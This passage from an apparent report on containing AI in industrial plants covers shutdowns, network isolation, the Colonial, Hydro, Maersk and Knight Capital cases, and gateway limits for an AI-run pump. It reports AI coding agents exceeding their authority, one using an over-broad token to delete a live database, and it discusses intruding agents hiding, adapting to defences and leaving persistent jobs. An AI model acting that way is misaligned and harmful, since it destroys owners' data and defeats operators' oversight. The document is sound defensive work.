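An AI system may have good reasons to read data from the safety system, but it does not need to change anything there. The FBI recommends a one-way gateway for software that needs the data, and an engineering workstation that never connects to any other network. Without remote write access, engineers have to visit the equipment to change it, which many owners dislike. The 61508 Association describes four designs. It calls full physical separation a "legacy concept", and the other three designs connect the safety and control systems to some degree. An owner who wants a safety system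 that an AI controller cannot alter may have to pay extra for the older, fully separate design.

A hard-wired trip gives stronger protection because it contains no program to alter. The hypothetical water plant could install a float switch in its tank, wired to cut power to the pump motor when the water reaches 4.5 metres. Even if an AI agent with every password in the utility then raised the set point to 9 metres, the tank would not overfill. Somebody has to test the switch, though, because the float could stick or an impatient technician could wire around it.

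Control and safety systems that are separate on paper can also have things in common. *Trips and Interlocks*, guidance posted on an instrumentation forum, lists the power supply, maintenance procedures and staff among them. If engineers use an AI assistant to write both the control program and the safety program, the two systems share that as well, and it could make the same mistake in each. Limits on what an authorised AI controller may command are useful, but if they run as software on the ordinary control system, whoever takes over that system can remove them.

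### When stopping is dangerous

The two shutdowns at Petro Rabigh were expensive but hurt nobody, partly because engineers had planned how the refinery should stop. In some processes, simply cutting the power to everything would cause the accident that the operators want to prevent.

In a refinery furnace, burners heat oil as it flows through metal tubes. Stopping the fuel is the right way to shut the furnace down, but the walls stay hot for some time, so if the oil also stops flowing, the oil left in the tubes can overheat and damage them. Unburned gas may also collect inside the furnace and can explode if operators relight the burners before blowing it out. The safe state for a glass furnace is hot, because molten glass that cools inside it can ruin it.

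Some chemical reactors run reactions that give off heat. A power cut stops the supply of new ingredients, but it also stops the cooling pump and the stirrer. The chemicals already inside keep reacting and get hotter, which makes them react faster, and the vessel may burst. Losing power is also dangerous in a hospital, where patients may depend on ventilators with limited battery life. If an AI agent gets into the computers that manage the hospital's electricity, staff should disconnect those computers and leave the power on.

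| Process | What to stop | What to keep going |
|---|---|---|
| Refinery furnace | Fuel | Flow of oil through the tubes |
| Heat-producing reactor | Supply of ingredients | Cooling and stirring |
| Hospital electricity | Remote commands | Mains supply, with generators ready |

People who are told to "shut it down" therefore need to know which parts to stop and in what order. Owners need to decide this in advance for each process, and also decide who will go to the equipment if it has to be operated by hand, as it was in Ukraine.

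The design of the safety system has to change too. If the safe state is "off", a spring that closes a valve when the power fails is enough. But a reactor also needs a cooling pump that keeps running, with its own power supply and controls. If the AI controller runs that pump, a safety system that only cuts off the ingredients still depends on the AI to prevent an explosion.

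## Colonial Pipeline, Norsk Hydro and Maersk: disconnecting, shutting down and rebuilding

Engineers can plan how a plant should stop, but they often have to act before they know how far an intruder has got. Three companies faced this problem after malware encrypted their office computers. Colonial Pipeline stopped its entire pipeline in 2021. The Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro isolated its plants in 2019 and kept most of its business running by hand. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost its network in 2017 before anyone could decide how to respond.

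None of these cases involved AI, but an owner who finds an AI agent in the office network would face the same choice. Colonial and Hydro were hit by ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can sell the owner the key. The malware at Maersk looked like ransomware, but its encryption was irreversible.

### Colonial Pipeline: a shutdown in 70 minutes

Colonial's pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from Gulf Coast refineries as far as New York Harbor, and supplies about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), the chief executive's statement to the US Senate, describes the morning of the attack. Just before 5 a.m. on Friday 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the IT network and told the control room supervisor, who ordered a halt. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and by 6:10 had confirmed that all 5,500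 miles of pipeline were closed.

Blount says that nobody knew where the attack had started or how far it had spread, and that the staff wanted to keep the malware out of the OT network if it was not already there. They could have done that without stopping the pipeline, by cutting the connections between the IT and OT networks. Stopping the pipeline made sense because the intruders might already have reached the OT network and been able to operate the pumps and valves. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), this possibility worried the executives most.

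Blount also answered senators' questions, which appear in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022). He said that even a one percent chance of a compromised OT system was worth a shutdown. Whether that is right depends on the costs. Let p be the chance that intruders can operate the controls, H the harm they would do, and C the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile if

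p × H > C.

At one percent, H has to be more than 100 times C. Suppose, for illustration, a day's closure costs 1 unit and an attack on the controls would do 300 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × 300 = 3 units, which justifies closing for up to three days but not for five. C therefore has to include the time needed to restart, which was hard for the supervisor to estimate at six in the morning. H could be much larger than in this example, because a burst fuel pipeline can kill people. By June, the security company Mandiant had found no evidence that the intruders had reached the OT network, but the supervisor could not have known that on 7 May.

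### Five days without the pipeline

Restarting took much longer than stopping. Staff in the control room could not see the state of the pipeline, so employees in the field read gauges and reported the numbers. These employees kept the line under pressure, which allowed a faster restart, and drove more than 29,000 miles to look for physical damage. Colonial ran some short sections by hand, but its operations team decided that repairing the necessary IT systems would be quicker than running the whole pipeline that way. Blount told the senators that many of the people who once ran the pipeline by hand had retired.

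The pipeline began to reopen on the evening of 12 May, after a shutdown of more than five days. Oil & Gas Journal's *Average US retail gasoline price exceeds $3/gal for first time* (2021) dates the return to normal operations to 15 May. Fuel moves through the line at about 5 miles an hour, so even then a delivery 1,000 miles away would take more than eight days.

By the fifth day of the shutdown, more than 1,000 stations in the Southeast had run out of fuel. Bussewitz, Amy and Calvan (2021) report that analysts blamed this mainly on panic buying, and that officials waived safety and environmental rules to speed up deliveries by truck, ship and rail. *US Gas Stations Still Shut, Prices at 7-Year High on Slow Recovery* (Claims Journal, 2021) reports that more than 15,000 stations were empty at the peak and that 11,667 still had no fuel on 17 May. Hart Energy found shortages even in some areas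 that the pipeline does not serve. A company that stops an essential service therefore has to tell the public quickly how long stocks will last, although it may not know when it can restart.

Colonial also paid a ransom of about $4.4 million on 8 May. It did not yet know how much of its network the attack had affected, and checking its backups took days. The backups turned out to be good, but the decryption key it had bought worked imperfectly.

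### Norsk Hydro: isolating plants and working by hand

Hydro discovered the attack on its systems during the night of 18 to 19 March 2019. In a statement on 19 March, it said it did not yet know the full extent of the attack. Norsk Hydro's *Hydro subject to cyber-attack* (2019), a notice to investors that afternoon, says the company had isolated all its plants and was switching to manual operation as far as possible. Like Colonial, Hydro acted without knowing where the malware was, but it cut connections and let each plant keep running if it could.

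According to Moody's, Norsk Hydro's smelters switched to manual operation, while several extrusion plants, which press aluminium into shapes such as window frames, had to shut down. The company's *Cyber-attack on Hydro* reports that the extrusion business had the worst disruption and losses. The other four businesses, including primary metal and energy, produced close to normal amounts, but with a lot of extra manual work.

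The work itself is probably part of the reason. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, and its staff have to keep it running because the metal hardens if the cells cool. An extrusion plant makes many different shapes to order, so if staff can't open the order system, they may not know what to make even though the press works. Companies can reduce this problem cheaply by printing the next few days' orders.

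Hydro never intended to pay the ransom, according to *Norsk Hydro metallurgical company suffers a ransomware cyber attack* (2019) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The company restored its data from backups, and staff checked and cleaned every PC and server. INCIBE put the losses at around €36 million "so far" on 1 April, so the final cost was probably higher. Good backups make it much easier to refuse to pay, but they do not make recovery quick, because staff still have to check the machines before restoring data to them.

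### Maersk: losing the login service

Maersk's staff had almost no time to disconnect anything. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) traces the attack to an update for Ukrainian tax software, which Maersk's office in Ukraine installed on a server on 22 June 2017. The update contained malware called NotPetya, which captured an administrator's credentials when the administrator used the server on 26 June. The next day NotPetya spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes, and within about an hour it had disabled the company's computers worldwide. Seventeen port terminals had trouble with their cranes or entry gates.

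NotPetya also destroyed the servers that checked logins. Like many companies, Maersk managed its accounts with Microsoft's Active Directory. The servers that run it, called domain controllers, store the list of accounts and control which computers and applications each person can use. Without them, staff cannot log in even to undamaged applications.

Maersk had about 150 domain controllers online, according to Quest's *Why Active Directory phased recovery is the difference between hours and weeks*. The controllers copied changes to one another, so any of them could replace one that failed. But the copies were not independent, and Bekker (2018) explains that this arrangement did not allow for losing all of them at once.

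Maersk's only clean copy of its login service survived by luck, on a domain controller that a power cut had taken offline. The controller was more likely in Lagos, Nigeria, than in Ghana, where Bekker and most other accounts place it. Two men who worked for Maersk put it in Lagos. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* (2025) gives that location, citing Adam Banks, who led the rebuilding. Andy Powell, a later head of security, gives the same location in Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. An owner can get the same protection deliberately by keeping a recent copy of the login service disconnected from every network.

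### The order in which Maersk rebuilt

Banks says the local administrator removed the server's hard drive and Maersk flew him and the drive out by company jet. Staff then used the copy to start a single domain controller on a Surface Pro, a tablet computer, which gave them a working list of accounts from which to rebuild the others. Deuby, writing for a company that sells recovery software, says Maersk took nine days to recover the whole login service.

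Maersk restored its applications after the login service because they depended on it. Its Linux machines, mainframes and storage network had escaped infection, so it still had backups to restore from. But the index of the backups was on an infected server and the internet telephones had failed, so staff could not look up what the backups contained or use the company's phones to ask colleagues.

Idaho National Laboratory reports that Maersk restored its global applications after 13 days and all its systems after several weeks. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation in the wake of A.P. Moller Maersk's global cyber attack* says the full rebuild took five weeks. *Maersk Reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 Servers to Recover From NotPetya Attack* (McNeil, 2018) differs from Idaho National Laboratory, which reports that Maersk replaced 49,000 computers and 3,500 servers. Maersk's former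 technology chief put the total cost at $350 million, of which $30 million went on recovery. Most of the loss came from business interruption, so a company that pays for faster recovery may save much more than it spends.

### What to disconnect first, and who decides

The best connection to cut first is one that an intruder could use to get in and that the plant can run without. This is usually remote access from outside. Colonial's intruders came in through an old VPN that the company no longer meant to use and that required only a password. The next candidate is the connection between IT and OT. Cutting connections inside the plant can leave operators unable to see or control the process, and stopping the process ends the service, so both should come later unless the intruder already has the controls.

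The order below is a suggestion based on the three cases, for a process that is safe to stop.

| Action | Who may order it | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Cut remote access from outside | Any operator or security analyst on duty | Whether a contractor is in the middle of remote work |
| Separate OT from IT | Shift supervisor | Whether operators can still log in and reach field crews |
| Separate plants, or parts of one plant | Shift supervisor and a process engineer | Whether each part can run alone |
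| Stop the process | Shift supervisor, or anyone who sees immediate danger | Which parts must keep running, and how long a restart takes |
| Reconnect | Plant manager and head of security together | Whether the systems on both sides are clean |

At Colonial, every employee has authority to stop work if the safety of the system is at risk, so the control-room supervisor could close the pipeline without waking the chief executive. This saves time, but a ransom note on one office computer can then lead someone to close a pipeline. An intruder who knows this could cause an outage without touching a controller. A company can lower the risk by letting junior staff cut connections freely but asking for stronger evidence before they stop the process. In a smelter or a hospital, where stopping is itself dangerous, the authority to stop everything should be narrower than at Colonial.

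Maersk shows the limit of any such table. Malware that spreads in seven minutes will probably finish before the shift supervisor is off the phone. Only barriers that are already in place, or that close automatically, can contain malware that fast. This is a good reason to keep plants separate in normal times, even though separation makes daily work less convenient.

### Four dependencies to check in advance

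Before separating the networks, an owner needs to know which office systems the plant uses. The login service is the most important one to check because so many other systems need it. A good test is to disconnect the office network during planned maintenance and ask an operator to log out and back in, because an operator who stays logged in may not notice that the login service is unavailable.

Billing and order systems affect the process less directly. Blount told the senators in June that Colonial was only then, that week, restoring seven finance systems it had lost on 7 May. The pipeline had been running for weeks by then, so it could evidently move fuel without them. An owner who can measure deliveries on site and send the bills later doesn't need to stop because billing is down. But if orders determine what the plant makes, as they may in an extrusion plant, staff need a copy they can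 read offline.

Intruders can get in through a remote maintenance link, but the plant may also need that link. If the only person who understands a turbine works for its manufacturer in another country, cutting the link also cuts off that person's help. The maintenance contract should specify how soon the manufacturer can send someone, and the plant should have its own copies of the manuals.

The last dependency is communications. Before anyone cuts the link, crews need radios or mobile phones that work without the office network, and a printed list of phone numbers.

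### A water utility that depends on an office login service

Suppose the hypothetical water utility's operators log in to SCADA through an Active Directory service in its office network. A security analyst finds that an AI agent has an administrator account on that service. If the utility leaves the office and SCADA networks connected, the agent can give itself an operator's account and change the tank's set point. If the utility disconnects them, operators who log out may not be able to log in again.

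The supervisor first needs to know how long the town can manage without SCADA. The tank stands at 3.5 metres, and the fire brigade needs at least 1.5. If the town draws the level down by no more than 0.4 metres an hour, the tank will last

(3.5 − 1.5) / 0.4 = 5 hours

even if the pump stops completely. A crew can reach the pump station in one hour. In fact the pump will probably keep running to its last set point.

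So the supervisor can cut the connection at once. She calls a crew on their mobile phones, sends someone to read the tank's level on site, and tells the operators to stay logged in. Then she has the office link and the contractor's remote link disconnected at the same time. Meanwhile, an operator gets a password from a sealed envelope and tries an emergency account that exists only on the SCADA computers. If the account works, the control room can carry on, and if it doesn't, the crew will still arrive with about four hours to spare.

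The answer changes if the tank holds only half an hour's water above the minimum, because losing the pump before the crew arrives would leave the fire brigade short of water. If the agent has not touched the set point, the supervisor might wait for the crew while the analyst tries to disable the agent's account. If the agent has already switched the pump off, waiting is worse, and she should cut the connection and try the emergency account immediately.

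In the longer term, the utility should give its OT network a separate login service that does not accept accounts from the office. This means more passwords for the staff and another system to maintain. A very small utility could manage with local accounts on a few computers, as long as each operator has their own and somebody removes the accounts of people who leave.

### What evidence permits reconnection

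Colonial scanned all its systems for malware and signs of compromise before it restarted, and Hydro went further by checking and cleaning every computer. A clean scan alone would be weak evidence that an AI agent that used valid accounts was gone, because there may be no malware to find.

To choose a safe backup, administrators need to know when the intrusion began. Microsoft's *Recovering Your Active Directory Forest* advises administrators who do not know when a failure occurred to investigate until they find backups from the last safe state, and it recommends keeping daily records of the service's health to help with this. At Colonial, the earliest evidence of the intruders dates from 29 April, according to Utility Dive, eight days before the ransom note. A backup of the login service from 5 May could therefore have contained an account that the intruders had made. One from 28 April would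 be safer, but it would still hold any password that the intruders stole later and nobody had changed, so administrators need new credentials even when they restore a clean copy.

At a minimum, the water utility would rebuild its login service from a copy older than the first trace of the agent and match every account to a person or a known program. Engineers would compare the controller's program and settings with offline master copies, and the tank level shown on the screen with the actual level in the tank. They would also search the SCADA computers for accounts and scheduled jobs that the agent had left behind.

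The utility can then reconnect in stages. It could begin by letting readings flow out to the office while blocking all incoming traffic, and restore remote control only after staff have watched the traffic for some time. Reconnecting should require signatures from both the plant manager, who wants the system back, and the head of security, who wants to be certain it is safe.

### How an AI agent differs from ransomware

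Colonial's employee learned of the attack from a ransom note on the screen. Ransomware attackers have to reveal the attack eventually because they want money, but an AI agent may have no reason to reveal itself. The utility would then have to declare an incident on weaker evidence, such as an administrator account that nobody can explain, and some of these alarms would be false. False alarms do less harm if the first response causes little disruption to the plant, such as cutting remote access.

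Ransomware's announcements can also mislead. NotPetya showed users a false disk-repair screen while it encrypted their files, and then a false ransom note. Specialists needed three days to work out how it operated, but after that they knew what any other copy would do. An AI agent may change its method from one day to the next, so analysing its past actions may not show what it will do later.

The difference matters most when defenders disconnect things one at a time. NotPetya could not detect that Maersk had blocked one route and look for another. An AI agent might, as the human intruders at Petro Rabigh did when they saw the investigation begin. If the agent is only exploring the office network, defenders may do better to take an hour to list its accounts and connections, using phones and paper that it can't monitor, and then cut them all at once, though the agent could reach the plant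 in that time. If it is already sending dangerous commands, they should immediately cut whatever they can.

A quiet network is also weaker evidence that a clean-up has worked when the intruder is an AI agent rather than ransomware. A computer that still contains active ransomware will probably start encrypting files again. An AI agent that has stopped acting may have lost its access or may be waiting, and the network logs could look the same in both cases. The decision to reconnect should therefore rest on what the staff have rebuilt and checked, with a quiet week as supporting evidence at most.

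An AI agent may be easier to deal with than NotPetya in one respect. Each copy of NotPetya ran by itself, so nobody could switch them all off from one place. If an agent depends on a model in a data centre, shutting down the model stops the agent from adapting further. Staff can then search for anything it left behind and rebuild as they would after ordinary malware.

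## Automation with authority from its owner: Knight Capital and the rules for AI in industrial plants

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroking firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its own trading system sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock exchanges in about 45 minutes. No intruder was involved, unlike at Colonial, Hydro and Maersk. The system was ordinary automation without AI, and Knight had given it permission to trade.

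An owner who lets an AI system run a pump takes a similar risk, because the AI has permission to send commands, including ones that turn out to be harmful.

### An update that missed one server

The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

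Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It used a program called SMARS to split some customer orders into smaller ones and send those to the exchanges. In late July, Knight began installing new code on its eight SMARS servers so that customers could use a New York Stock Exchange scheme starting on 1 August. A technician did not copy the code to the eighth server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

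The eighth server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. The other seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg.

When Knight still used Power Peg, the function counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. On 1 August, Power Peg therefore kept sending orders after customers' orders were complete. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or nearly 19,000 for each order.

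### Forty-five minutes of valid orders

Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. Staff had to know the limit because the monitoring screen did not show it, and the screen's figures lagged when trading was heavy.

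Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Together these positions grew by an average of

$6.65 billion / 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second,

so a $2 million limit that blocked further orders would have acted almost immediately.

Meanwhile, the technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the exchanges. At one point they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. Customers' orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too.

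Intrusion detection would have found nothing, because there was no malware, stolen password or unfamiliar connection. Each order came from an approved server and looked normal. Only a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it would have revealed the fault, and the SEC found that Knight had no control that made this comparison.

### The controls Knight lacked

Knight needed automatic limits on both its rate of trading and the whole firm's total exposure. A rate limit would have stopped a program that made thousands of trades for one customer order. An exposure limit would also have caught a slower fault that stayed below the rate limit. Knight knew how to build such controls, because it already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

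Knight also needed a way to stop SMARS from outside, by cutting its connection to the exchanges. An external stop works even when nobody understands the fault. Disconnecting SMARS would have been fairly safe, because customers could have taken their orders to other brokers. Staying connected cost Knight an average of $10 million a minute.

After the stop, staff could have gone back to an earlier version of the software, but only if they had tested it with the flagged orders that customers were now sending. The old code had been harmless with the old orders, so testing it with those would not have revealed the danger.

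Finally, someone needed the authority to shut the system down, as the control-room supervisor had at Colonial. Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Without that guidance, engineers will probably keep looking for the fault, because disconnecting a broker from the market is a serious step to take on their own initiative.

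An earlier accident could have led Knight to add these controls. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. The losses of August 2012 nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

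### PocketOS: a credential that allowed too much

In April 2026 an AI agent caused a smaller accident at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the agent deleted the live database in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

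The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it ran into a credential that did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for a credential that would let it delete the volume and found a token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it allowed any action in the account, including deletions. The volume held the live data and its backups, and the newest other copy Crane could restore was three months old.

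Unlike Knight's software, the agent had exceeded its authority, because PocketOS had asked it to work only on the test copy. Railway's servers could not detect this, and they carried out the command because it came with a valid token.

Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but admits the website did not make it obvious which one to choose. Each company had an interest in blaming the other. On either account, PocketOS kept a credential without knowing how much it allowed.

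Tom's Hardware also reports that Railway later recovered the data. Railway now waits 48 hours before deleting anything, so that customers can cancel the deletion. This works for data, but a flooded street can't be undone two days later, so most limits in a plant have to take effect before the command reaches the equipment.

Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The evidence that the rules did not stop the agent is stronger, because its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and it deleted the database anyway.

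Fortune (2025) reports a similar case in which a Replit agent changed live systems during a declared freeze, despite instructions to wait for human approval. An owner who wants to prevent an action has to remove the permission for it, since an instruction alone may not be enough.

### What CISA and its partners advise

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the joint guidance with the Australian cyber agency and partners in five other countries, asks owners to follow four principles:

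1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and how to train staff to work with it.
2. Consider whether AI is the right tool for the job in an OT environment, and what it would do to data security.
3. Establish governance, with clear responsibilities and thorough testing.
4. Build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms.

The agencies want owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions, and they say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They warn that when an AI directly influences control, a problem can grow before operators notice it. Knight's experience supports this warning, but the warning may not go far enough, because senior staff at Knight noticed the problem and trading still continued.

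The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends readings out and the AI has no permanent connection back in. This suits an AI that only gives advice, such as the software in the guidance's two extended examples, which predicts when a machine will need maintenance. But an AI that runs a pump has to send commands into the plant, so its owner must open an inbound connection and restrict it as much as possible.

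The agencies also say that any process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and that owners should decide beforehand how bad the AI's results must get to trigger the switch. Operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, so the agencies recommend training them to check its output by other means, such as a separate sensor or their own senses.

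CISA and its partners also want the incident response plan to cover both attacks on the AI system and failures of the AI itself, and to include steps for bypassing or replacing it. At the water plant, this part of the plan could be a single page on how the night shift can disconnect the AI and what the pump will do next.

### Which rules are binding

The guidance is voluntary, according to its disclaimer. It does not replace existing law, so a plant still has to obey the safety and security rules for its industry. Those rules may not mention AI, and the agencies note that current international standards for AI are mostly about IT.

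Knight, in contrast, broke a binding rule, the market access rule that the SEC adopted in 2010 to make brokers control the risks of sending orders to the exchanges. The rule requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset financial limits, review their controls every year, and have their chief executive certify that the controls comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

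The rule had applied to Knight for about a year before the failure, so a binding rule is not enough by itself. Knight's compliance staff had mainly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, which was not what the rule required. A regulator that wanted to make the advice on AI compulsory would do better to require a demonstration, such as the owner disconnecting the AI while an inspector watches.

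Until then, owners can make some of the advice binding through contracts. The agencies suggest that contracts require vendors to disclose the AI features in their products and to let the operator control when those features are on. A utility could refuse to buy a pump controller unless its operators can switch off the AI and keep using the controller's other functions.

### Access that expires

PocketOS's token still worked long after Crane had created it for a small task. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and the US departments of war, energy and state, recommends shorter-lived access. Under zero trust, every user and program has to prove who they are and what they may do, even inside the network, and the owner assumes that an intruder has already got in. This document is also advice, and CISA's announcement (2026) presents it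 as a guide to assist organisations that have OT.

The guide is about access in general, but several of its recommendations would make it easier to take control away from an AI:

- Owners should grant powerful access only when someone needs it, and only for a limited time. Many already do this for equipment vendors, who can connect only during an agreed maintenance period.
- Passwords and tokens should be in a secure store, called a vault, that can change them regularly.
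- Where a controller allows it, owners should set permission to read or write each individual data point. An AI could then be able to change a pump's speed but not its program.

If Crane's token had expired when he finished with the web addresses, it would have been useless to the agent.

Expiring access can also cause accidents, for instance if an engineer's permission runs out halfway through an emergency repair. CISA therefore calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests special accounts that last only a short time and leave a detailed record. An AI should never be able to reach those accounts. Many older controllers cannot check who is sending a command, so the owner has to put the check in front of the controller.

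### A gateway for the water plant

Suppose the hypothetical water utility fits a variable-speed drive to its pump and lets an AI choose the speed to save electricity. The PLC keeps its conventional program, which starts the pump at full speed when the tank's water level falls below 3 metres and stops it at 4 metres. The AI runs on a server at Level 3 and sends its chosen speeds to a gateway, a small computer in front of the PLC. The PLC accepts only these speeds from the AI.

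The gateway and the PLC enforce the limits below. The figures are only illustrative.

| Limit | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 70 to 100 percent of full speed | Below 70 percent the pump barely lifts water to the tank |
| Rate of change | 5 percentage points every 10 minutes | Sudden changes send pressure surges through the pipes |
| Expiry of a command | 15 minutes | The pump should not keep following an AI that has failed |
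| Expiry of the AI's authority | End of the shift | An operator has to decide to renew it |

If the AI requests 40 percent, the gateway rejects the command and records it. Going from 100 percent to 70 takes the AI about an hour.

If a command expires before a new one arrives, the PLC goes back to its conventional program. The timer has to be in the PLC because a crashed gateway could not cancel its last command. Anyone on duty may also disconnect the gateway at once with a switch on the control-room wall.

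This makes containment much easier than cutting off the office login service. The supervisor can disconnect the AI without first working out how long the tank will last, because the PLC takes over and keeps the town supplied with water. The cost of a false alarm is a slightly higher electricity bill.

Expiring authority also helps with programs that an agent leaves behind. A scheduled job on the server could keep sending speeds after the provider had shut down the model, but only until the end of the shift, unless it could renew the authority itself. Renewal should therefore require an operator's credential, which is not stored on the AI's server.

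The fallback has to work when the utility needs it. Power Peg stopped working safely because Knight changed the code around it and never retested it. The PLC's conventional program could fail in the same way if the town has grown or a technician has moved the level sensor. The utility could run the pump without the AI for one day a month, preferably a busy one, and repeat the test after any change to the equipment. These tests would also give the operators practice.

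The gateway can fail too. Anyone who can change its settings can remove the limits, so only an engineer standing in front of it should be able to change those settings. The tank still needs its float switch, for the same reasons that an independent safety system was important at Petro Rabigh.

### Permitted commands that add up to harm

On a hot evening when electricity is expensive, the AI lowers the pump to 70 percent and repeats the command every ten minutes. At that speed the pump adds 0.1 metres an hour to the tank, and the town takes out 0.4. The tank starts at 3.5 metres, and the fire brigade needs at least 1.5. The level falls by 0.3 metres an hour, so it reaches the fire brigade's minimum after

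(3.5 − 1.5) / 0.3 ≈ 6.7 hours.

The AI sends about 40 commands in that time, and the gateway accepts all of them. Each one is within the range and arrives before the previous one expires. Knight's orders were similar in that any one of them alone would have been harmless.

The gateway therefore needs a limit on the result as well, which here is the water level. It should read the level from a sensor that the AI cannot alter. The utility sets two thresholds:

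| Water level | Time at 70 percent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | 0 | The AI controls the speed |
| 2.5 m | 3 hours 20 minutes | The AI needs an operator's approval to continue |
| 2.0 m | 5 hours | The PLC takes over, whatever the operator has approved |
| 1.5 m | 6 hours 40 minutes | The fire brigade's minimum, which the tank should not reach |

The lower threshold allows for a breakdown. If the pump fails completely when the tank is at 2 metres, the water lasts another (2.0 − 1.5) / 0.4 = 1.25 hours before it reaches the minimum, and a crew can reach the pump station in one hour. If the pump works, it runs at full speed and adds 0.6 metres an hour, so the level rises by 0.2 metres an hour even when the town is using the most water.

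An AI could also wear out the equipment without moving the water level much, by raising the pump's speed by 5 points, lowering it by 5 ten minutes later, and repeating this all day. Each change is within the limit, but together they come to 30 points an hour. A normal day might need 120 points, as the pump speeds up and slows down for the morning and evening peaks. If the gateway allows 150 points a day, it ends the AI's control after five hours of this. The cap may be too low on an unusual day, but the only effect is that the PLC takes over early.

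Combinations of equipment are harder to set limits for. If the utility adds a second pump on the same pipe, with its own gateway, each gateway might allow its pump to run at full speed even though the two together would burst the pipe. The utility then needs a limit on the combined flow or pressure. The number of combinations grows quickly as equipment is added, and engineers can only write limits for those they have thought of. To catch the rest, operators have to monitor how the process itself behaves. Researchers have studied this kind of monitoring on industrial test plants.

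### Operators who approve without checking

Below 2.5 metres, the AI has to ask an operator every ten minutes whether it may continue at 70 percent. If a busy operator clicks "yes" each time, the level keeps falling and reaches 2 metres after ten approvals. The PLC then takes over, and the operator cannot prevent this by approving another request, so the limit holds even if she approves requests carelessly.

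Careful people do this too. Fortune (2026) describes how an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, used Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. A setup mistake on his new laptop led the agent to erase the live system, including a database with years of course data. He recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff, and wrote that he had "over-relied" on the agent by letting it handle the changes from start to finish.

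The number of requests also matters. If an AI asks for approval 60 times a day and a proper check takes four minutes, the operator has to spend four hours a day on checks. She will almost certainly stop doing them properly, especially if nearly all the requests are harmless. If the gateway handles the routine commands and passes on only three requests a day, the checks take 12 minutes.

The utility can also make it harder to approve a request without thinking. The screen could show the predicted water level for the next few hours and prompt the operator to type in the current level from a separate gauge. If she does not respond, the request should lapse and the PLC should take over.

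To test whether operators actually check requests, the utility could occasionally send one they ought to refuse, and have the gateway discard it if they approve. It should tell them beforehand that it runs these tests, but not when. If they approve several such requests, the utility cannot count their approval as a safeguard, and should raise the level at which the PLC takes over.

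## Industrial test plants: how fast AI agents act and how soon the process reveals them

The gateway at the hypothetical water plant limits an AI that the owner connected. An AI agent that breaks in may get around the gateway, and the owner then has to notice it and cut it off before it does damage. How much time the owner has depends on how fast the agent works and how soon its actions become visible. Researchers have studied both in test plants, which have industrial equipment but no customers.

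### Eight objectives in a Virginia laboratory

On 6 October 2026, the American contractor Booz Allen Hamilton reported that AI models had reached all eight objectives it set them in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that imitates a factory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* lists hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), the equipment came from several manufacturers and the network had office, intermediate and production zones.

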